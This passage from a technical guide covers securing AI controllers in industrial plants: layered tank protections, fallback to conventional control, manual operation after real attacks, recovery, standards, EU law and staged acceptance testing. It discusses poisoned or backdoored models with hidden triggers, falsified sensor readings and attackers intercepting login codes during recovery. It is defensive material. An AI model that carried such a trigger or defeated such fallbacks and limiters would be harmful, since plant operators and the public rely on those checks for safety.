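A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes a spring, even if the controller is compromised. The exhaust valves at Natanz instead depended on pressure sensors, and Langner thinks Stuxnet changed the sensors' calibration.

The tank's equivalent is an overflow pipe at 9.5 m³ that leads to a catch basin. Engineers have to size the pipe for several simultaneous failures, because an attacker can cause them deliberately. With the inlet fully open and the outflow running, the pipe has to carry 0.4 m³ per minute. If the attacker also stops the outlet pump, the pipe has to carry 0.6 m³ per minute, and a 12 m³ basin fills in 20 minutes instead of 30.

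The table shows when each layer would act if an attacker demanded the maximum inflow at 6 m³, assuming every earlier layer had failed.

| Layer | Inlet fully open | Inflow capped at 0.25 m³ per minute | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limiter | 4 minutes | 43 minutes | False readings from its sensors, or access to its program |
| High-level switch | 7.5 minutes | 60 minutes | Access to its setting, or to the switch itself if it is hard-wired |
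| Overflow pipe at 9.5 m³ | 8.75 minutes | 70 minutes | Physical access to the pipe |
| No protection left: the tank overflows | 10 minutes | 80 minutes | |

Mechanical devices prevent only the harm they were designed for. An overflow pipe doesn't stop a tank from running empty, and a relief valve doesn't stop a reactor from making the wrong product. Sometimes engineers can choose equipment too weak to do harm, such as a dosing pump that can't add a dangerous amount of chlorine even at full speed.

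### Decide when to disconnect the AI

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to make sure their incident response plans include ways to bypass or replace the AI. For the tank, the plan could require switching to the conventional loop if the limiter takes over, the model file no longer matches its known-good copy, or the gauge and screen readings differ by more than 0.5 m³.

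How much evidence operators need before switching away from the AI depends on how well the process runs without it. The tank runs well without AI, so one suspicious sign is enough. Even a detector that gives a false alarm every six weeks would cause only about nine unnecessary switches a year. If a process runs badly without AI, operators might want a second, independent sign first, unless the process could do harm before they had checked for one.

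Operators should hand control to the fallback and confirm that the valve responds before they disconnect the AI's computer from the network. If someone unplugs the computer first, the PLC may keep using its last set point. Operators should leave the computer switched on until investigators have copied its memory, because some malware leaves few traces on the disk.

The conventional loop is no safer than the AI if an attacker has falsified the level reading they both use. In that case, the loop needs a different sensor, or someone has to set the valve by hand while watching the gauge.

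### Run the plant by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. The attacks came within 30 minutes of one another, according to CISA, and about 225,000 customers lost power. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the outages lasted several hours.

Staff restored power by switching to manual operation and disconnecting the infected computers from the grid, according to a report covered by Insurance Journal (2016). CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* adds that operators had to intervene on site because the attackers had tampered with firmware, the basic software built into devices. The companies restored power quickly, but NDTV's *Sophisticated Attackers Hacked Ukrainian Electric Grid* reports that the affected sites were still operating under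 constraints more than two months later.

Manual operation is easier for a power grid, where a breaker is either open or closed, than for a distillation column, where operators must continually adjust several valves that affect one another.

The aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to keep factories running without many of its computers after a cyber attack on 19 March 2019. Norsk Hydro's *2019 cyber attack on Hydro* reports that four of its five business areas produced close to normal, but relied on labour-intensive workarounds and manual procedures. In the fifth, Extruded Solutions, three units were producing at 70 to 80 per cent of normal a week after the attack, and the Building Systems unit was almost at a standstill, according to AlCircle's *Hydro's Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*. Norsk Hydro estimated that the first full week cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian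 kroner, or about $40 million, mostly from lost margins and sales in Extruded Solutions.

Since units of the same company coped so differently with the same attack, a plant should test manual operation separately for each process. At the tank, an operator might try to set the inlet valve to 0.2 m³ per minute and be off by 5 per cent. The volume in the tank would then drift by 0.6 m³ an hour, so an hourly visit would be enough while the outflow stayed constant. But if the outflow rose to 0.3 m³ per minute just after a visit, the tank would be nearly empty by the next one. An operator would then have to check the tank more often and might have no time for other equipment.

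Operators can run a process by hand only if they have kept their skills. Experienced staff used to set the valves of the ENEOS column by hand, but people hired since the AI took over may never have done so. CISA recommends testing manual controls regularly. If each of five shift crews ran a process by hand for four hours every three months, that would take 80 hours a year, less than 1 per cent of the time. The crews should practise under supervision and with the safety system active. They should also sometimes practise without their usual screens, which might be unavailable or wrong in an attack.

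### Restore the models, rules and data

Before restoring anything, investigators have to find out when the intruder first got in, because any backup made after that may be compromised. At Petro Rabigh, the intruder got in at least 90 days before the August shutdown. The attackers in Ukraine had been studying the grid's systems for about six months, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*. A plant that kept daily backups for only 30 days would have had no clean copy in either case. Some offline copies should therefore go back at least a year.

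An old copy of the model may no longer fit the plant. If engineers have replaced the outlet pump since they stored the copy, they have to test the restored controller again or retrain it on data they trust.

The order of the work matters because one infected machine can reinfect the others:

1. Rebuild the engineering workstation from clean installation files, since it programs the PLCs.
2. Reload and check the safety system, then test it physically. At the tank, engineers fill it with water until the switch closes the inlet.
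3. Reload the PLC programs and run the process on conventional control.
4. Restore the historian, the model, the rules and the training data, and compare their hashes with a list stored elsewhere.
5. Let the AI calculate commands without carrying them out, and compare them with those of a known-good copy on a separate computer.
6. Return control to the AI, at first within narrow limits.

Norsk Hydro checked and cleaned all its PCs and servers, and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. Rebuilding takes longer than cleaning but is less likely to leave malware behind.

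Safety controllers can be particularly hard to check. Triton altered firmware in the controllers' memory, so checking only the stored safety program could have missed it. Schneider Electric offered to analyse data from each controller for traces of the malware, but ICS-CERT notes that it has required a support contract for this since February 2019. Plants should find out what help their supplier offers before they need it.

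The attackers may also interfere with the recovery. E&E News reports that when Petro Rabigh changed its passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders changed the phone numbers on some accounts so that they received the codes. According to the FBI, they later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. The recovery team therefore needs to confirm phone numbers in person and keep its plans and messages off the compromised network.

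Matching hashes and successful tests don't prove that a plant is clean, because they cover only what engineers thought to check. Before restarting, they should also be able to explain how the attack caused what they saw. In June 2017, Petro Rabigh restarted after a shutdown that nobody had properly explained. Windows logs showed that the attackers had logged in remotely to the safety workstation, so a security investigation then might have found them two months earlier.

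## Judge whether the plant is secure enough

Before a plant restarts after an attack or a new controller goes into service, someone has to decide from incomplete evidence whether to accept the system. No law or standard yet specifies how much evidence is enough for a learned controller, but several documents help with parts of the question.

### What nine agencies advise

The most relevant document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a 25-page guide dated 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC produced it with the NSA, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

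The guide is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, but the agencies say it may also help with other logic-based automation, which would include expert systems. Each of its four principles gives the person accepting a system something to ask:

1. **Understand AI.** Do the staff know how this system can fail, and who is responsible for each part of it?
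2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Does the task need AI, or would an established method do?
3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Who approves changes, and what must a new version pass first?
4. **Embed safety and security practices.** Can operators see what the AI is doing and run the plant without it?

The answer to the second question can rule out the learned controller before testing starts. A simple loop already keeps the example tank near 6 m³, so the owner should reject the learned controller unless it brings some measurable benefit. NSA (2025) likewise advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guide shows how to define the required benefit in advance. In its fictional example, an AI system has to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent.

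Both of the guide's worked examples are about predictive maintenance, and neither involves AI that moves a valve. This may reflect who helped write the guide. The agencies thank six companies, of which only BP runs industrial plants. The other five, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, sell network or security products. Some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also contributed.

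Following the guide is voluntary. CISA and ASD's ACSC acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. A supplier's certificate for an AI standard is therefore only a first step in judging whether the plant is secure.

### What standards and certificates add

IEC 62443, the standard that recommends zones, has separate parts for plant owners, suppliers and components. The owners' part now has a maturity model (IEC, 2024), which an assessor can use to grade how well a plant follows its security procedures. IEC is also revising the part on how suppliers develop products. The component requirements come under seven headings, including user authentication, system integrity and restricted data flow. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) would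 amend these requirements in Europe.

ISASecure, a subsidiary of the automation society ISA, has certified products and suppliers against this standard since 2010. ISA is now developing a stricter scheme with the NSA for equipment in US national security systems (ISA, 2026). Such certificates are useful evidence about a PLC's security, but a certified PLC that rejects commands from every unapproved computer will still carry out a harmful command from the approved one.

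Functional safety, the subject of IEC 61508, is about whether protective equipment works when needed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The tank's high-level switch is a conventional safety function guarding AI-controlled equipment, which is the easiest arrangement to accept because an assessor can check the switch without understanding the model.

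According to the certification company Nemko, the report's suggested designs include a backup without AI, fixed limits on the AI's output, and several AI models that vote. Voting protects least against malware, because models trained on the same poisoned records may output the same wrong command.

A more detailed series is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, it will consider how security threats affect an AI system's safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

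Safety calculations often assume that two devices rarely fail together. This is reasonable when parts wear out, but wrong if one stolen login can change both devices. In slides on the work of the IEC's automation committee, Belliardi (2026) states that the hazard analysis must include cyber security throughout the safety life cycle. Whoever accepts the tank should check that the hazard analysis covers cyber security, because a certificate for the switch alone won't show this.

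Stouffer, Pease and colleagues' *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), or NIST SP 800-82, is the main US guide. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and digital twins for the next edition. The draft came out in September, but AI did not appear in the list of changes in the announcement, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026).

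The European standards body ETSI (2026) has an AI security standard with 13 principles that cover a system from design to retirement. It deals with data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, but it applies to AI that contains deep neural networks. Yokogawa's algorithm at Fadhili is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, according to Engineer Live, and kernel methods are a different technique from deep neural networks. The standard may therefore not cover one of the best-known closed-loop controllers, or any expert system. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists chatbots, fraud detection and legal research among the examples in the accompanying guide, so engineers have to work out for themselves how the principles apply to a valve.

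The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Document | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Standard, with certification | Owners' part reissued in August 2024; revisions of the supplier and component parts still in draft |
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety standard, with certification | Second edition dates from 2010; ask which edition a certificate cites |
| NIST SP 800-82 | Guide | Revision 3 is the latest final edition; comments on the Revision 4 draft were due by 30 November 2026 |
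| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard | Announced on 14 January 2026; replaces the specification TS 104 223 as the one to put in contracts |
| EU AI Act | Law | In force; rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law | As adopted, manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and the main duties start on 11 December 2027 |

ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so searches for newer US documents should include both terms.

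### When European law applies

The EU AI Act applies its strictest technical rules to high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The cybersecurity rules require suppliers of these systems to address attacks including data poisoning and misleading inputs.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A plant's controller qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

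A controller that only saves pumping energy at a waterworks therefore probably falls outside the definition, while one that sets the chlorine dose probably falls inside it, whatever its supplier calls it. The example tank is harder to classify. If it held a toxic liquid, a controller fault would cause a spill only if the high-level switch also failed, and the definition does not specify whether to take the switch into account. The owner should ask the supplier for its classification and reasons in writing.

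| Use of the AI | Rules | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment or another listed product that needs outside assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a machine that needs outside assessment | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements that the Commission has to add | By 2 August 2028 |
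| Optimisation only, with no danger to anyone if it fails | No high-risk rules for safety components | |

The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP explains that machine manufacturers should in principle need only one assessment, for the complete machine including its AI.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another postponement, because the new dates are fixed. Systems in service by those dates generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. A plant that installs a controller in 2027 should ask whether its supplier considers retraining a significant design change.

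The Cyber Resilience Act sets requirements for manufacturers of hardware and software. If a high-risk AI system meets them, the European Union treats it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too. This spares suppliers duplicate work, but the buyer should still ask whether the supplier's risk assessment covered poisoned records and falsified readings.

### Whether AI should control equipment without a person

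CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. ENEOS and Aramco already let learned controllers set valves by themselves, but this conflicts with the advice less than it seems to. The agencies don't call for a ban, and their table of uses includes small models in local controllers that balance loads. For AI that changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds or alternative sensors that give people a point at which to intervene. In its summary, NSA asks for a person only in critical decisions.

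The agencies cite safety and latency as reasons for the limit. AI can drift as the process changes, and its decisions are hard to explain. Human involvement also keeps operators in practice for emergencies. As for latency, AI may respond too slowly for the process, particularly if it runs in the cloud. But adding a person slows the response further, so latency is a reason to keep AI out of fast loops altogether.

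The main practical argument for closed-loop control is that operators can't carefully check every command. The tank's controller issues a command every minute, or 1,440 a day. If an operator spent 20 seconds checking each one, a single tank would take eight hours of work a day. Operators would soon stop checking carefully and approve commands out of habit.

Having an operator approve commands also does little against falsified readings. If the error in the tank's level reading grows by 0.05 m³ a minute, the screen shows a steady level, so the operator would have no reason to reject any of the roughly 70 commands that fill the tank to the switch. An operator would notice if a tampered model kept requesting 0.6 m³ a minute, but a safety limiter would also stop the filling in time, and fatigue wouldn't affect it.

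People are more useful for noticing what the instruments don't measure. An operator may know that a contractor is working on the outlet pump, or smell solvent near a flange. It makes sense to ask for approval before the AI goes outside its usual range, and to let the conventional loop run the tank until someone answers. The AI Act similarly requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems, but not that they approve every action.

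The deployments show that closed-loop control can work for long periods. Engineer Live reports that operators at Fadhili saw a steadier process and intervened manually far less often. Measurements of how quickly operators notice when a learned controller goes wrong would help to settle the dispute, but neither the agencies nor the companies give any. Fewer interventions could mean that the controller rarely needs help, or that operators have stopped watching it closely.

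Engineer Live also says the agents can adapt to situations that were not in their training. If so, they will cope better with a hot day or an unusual feed, but nobody has checked their commands in those situations. Before installation, the engineers tested responses to process disturbances and behaviour near operating limits, but the article mentions no simulated attacks.

On this evidence, closed-loop control is acceptable where independent equipment prevents serious harm and the plant can run safely without the AI. A person's approval can't replace either condition. If a reactor can overheat in 30 seconds, the protection has to use fixed logic, because neither an operator nor a learned controller is dependable enough in that time. If the learned controller is the only thing that would prevent a fault from injuring someone, the person responsible should refuse to allow closed-loop control.

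### Accept the controller in stages

The agencies' sequence of tests starts with rough simulations because they let engineers try many versions quickly. More realistic tests follow before any on the live plant, including hardware in the loop, in which real control equipment runs a simulated process. The guide gives no durations or pass marks, so the table lists suggested ones for the tank. A more dangerous process would need stricter ones.

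| Stage | Evidence needed to continue | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The controller passes the tests with falsified readings and does its normal job at least as well as the conventional loop | An error of 0.5 m³ or less takes the true level outside 5 to 7 m³ |
| Hardware in the loop | The real limiter holds the simulated tank below 8.5 m³ against a hostile program; the fallback starts after two missed updates | One unsafe command gets through, or the fallback fails once |
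| Shadow running for four weeks, including a cleaning and a restart | Engineers can explain every command that differs from the conventional loop's by more than 0.05 m³ per minute | A difference has no explanation, or the AI's login turns out to have write access |
| Limited control for three months, with an inflow of 0.15 to 0.25 m³ per minute | The limiter acts only in planned drills, and every shift crew has switched to the fallback | The limiter acts unexpectedly, the gauge and screen differ by more than 0.5 m³, or a hash doesn't match |
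| Full control, with an inflow of 0 to 0.6 m³ per minute | The same checks and drills continue | Any condition from limited control, or an unapproved change to the model, the PLC or the tank |

The most valuable security test comes in the second stage, when engineers replace the AI with a program that uses every permission the AI has to try to overfill or empty the simulated tank. If the limiter and fallback withstand this, they should also withstand a poisoned model with no more permissions than that program. The test has to include falsified readings.

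The PLC may keep using its last set point during the two missed updates. If that set point was 0.6 m³ per minute, the tank gains 0.8 m³ before the fallback starts.

In shadow running, the AI calculates commands from live readings but can't carry them out. Instability may first appear under limited control, when the AI's commands begin to move real liquid. If the outflow changes so much that the narrow range is no longer enough, the conventional loop takes over.

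Engineers should write down the stop conditions before the trial begins, because once a controller is saving money, people will find reasons to call a warning sign harmless. The operator on shift needs the authority to stop the trial without asking anyone. After a stop, the controller should go back at least one stage. The agencies also warn against exposing production data in test environments, which are often less well protected than the plant.

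### What tests can and can't prove

A trial without failures supports a weaker claim than most people expect. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, a trial of T years without one gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about

3/T failures per year

Three months of limited control therefore support a claim of fewer than 12 failures a year. One year supports a claim of fewer than three, and ENEOS ran its controller for about that long before formally adopting it. Showing that a controller fails less than once in ten years would take 30 years.

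Independent protection allows much stronger claims. Suppose the controller fills the tank to the high-level switch 12 times a year, and the switch fails one time in 100. The liquid would then rise past the switch about once in eight years. Adding an overflow pipe that also fails one time in 100 would reduce spills to about once in 800 years. This calculation assumes that the devices fail independently, but an attacker may be able to make them fail together.

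Hidden triggers show the limits of testing most clearly. If a trigger responds to one situation in a million, 100,000 random tests have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about three million tests, which a fast simulator could run. But if the trigger is one of the 10²⁰ combinations that 20 inputs can produce, reaching the same chance would take nearly ten billion years at 1,000 tests a second. A targeted search may do better if engineers guess the type of trigger, but finding nothing would not prove that no trigger exists.

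| Claim | Can a test support it? |
|---|---|
| This is the model file the supplier approved | Yes, by comparing hashes on a clean computer |
| The PLC refuses inflow targets above its cap | Yes, by sending them; repeat after any change to the PLC |
| The switch closes the inlet at 9 m³ | Yes, by filling the tank with water; repeat regularly |
| The controller withstands falsified readings | Only for the kinds and sizes of error tested, unless there is a mathematical proof |
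| Operators will notice an attack in time | Partly, through unannounced drills |
| The training data were never altered | No; signed records are better evidence |
| The model has no hidden trigger | No |
| The plant contains no malware | No |

The owner can often replace an untestable claim with one that tests can support. Although nobody can show that the tank's model has no hidden trigger, engineers can test the switch and show that, while it works, no command the model can send will raise the liquid above 9 m³. A trigger could still spoil a product or wear out a valve within the permitted range, and the owner has to decide whether that risk is worth the savings.

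### When to refuse

However well the controller performs, the tank's owner should refuse the system if one network login can change both the controller and its safety switch, if the tank can't run safely without the AI, or if the supplier can replace the model without the plant's approval. More testing of the model would not correct any of these faults.

Other gaps justify a conditional acceptance. For example, if the supplier can't show where all the training data came from, the controller could stay in limited control until engineers have retrained it on signed records. The agencies want senior leaders to commit to overseeing AI, and they stress that people remain responsible for safety. Someone with the authority to refuse should therefore sign the acceptance, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the energy savings.

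That person accepts only a particular version in a particular plant. The document should list the hashes of the model and the PLC program, the permitted range of commands, the remaining risks and the date of the next review. A new model goes back to simulation, and new PLC software goes back to hardware-in-the-loop testing. A change to the tank requires an updated simulator and at least another period of shadow running. The ENEOS controller kept working after such a change, but nobody can rely on that without testing.
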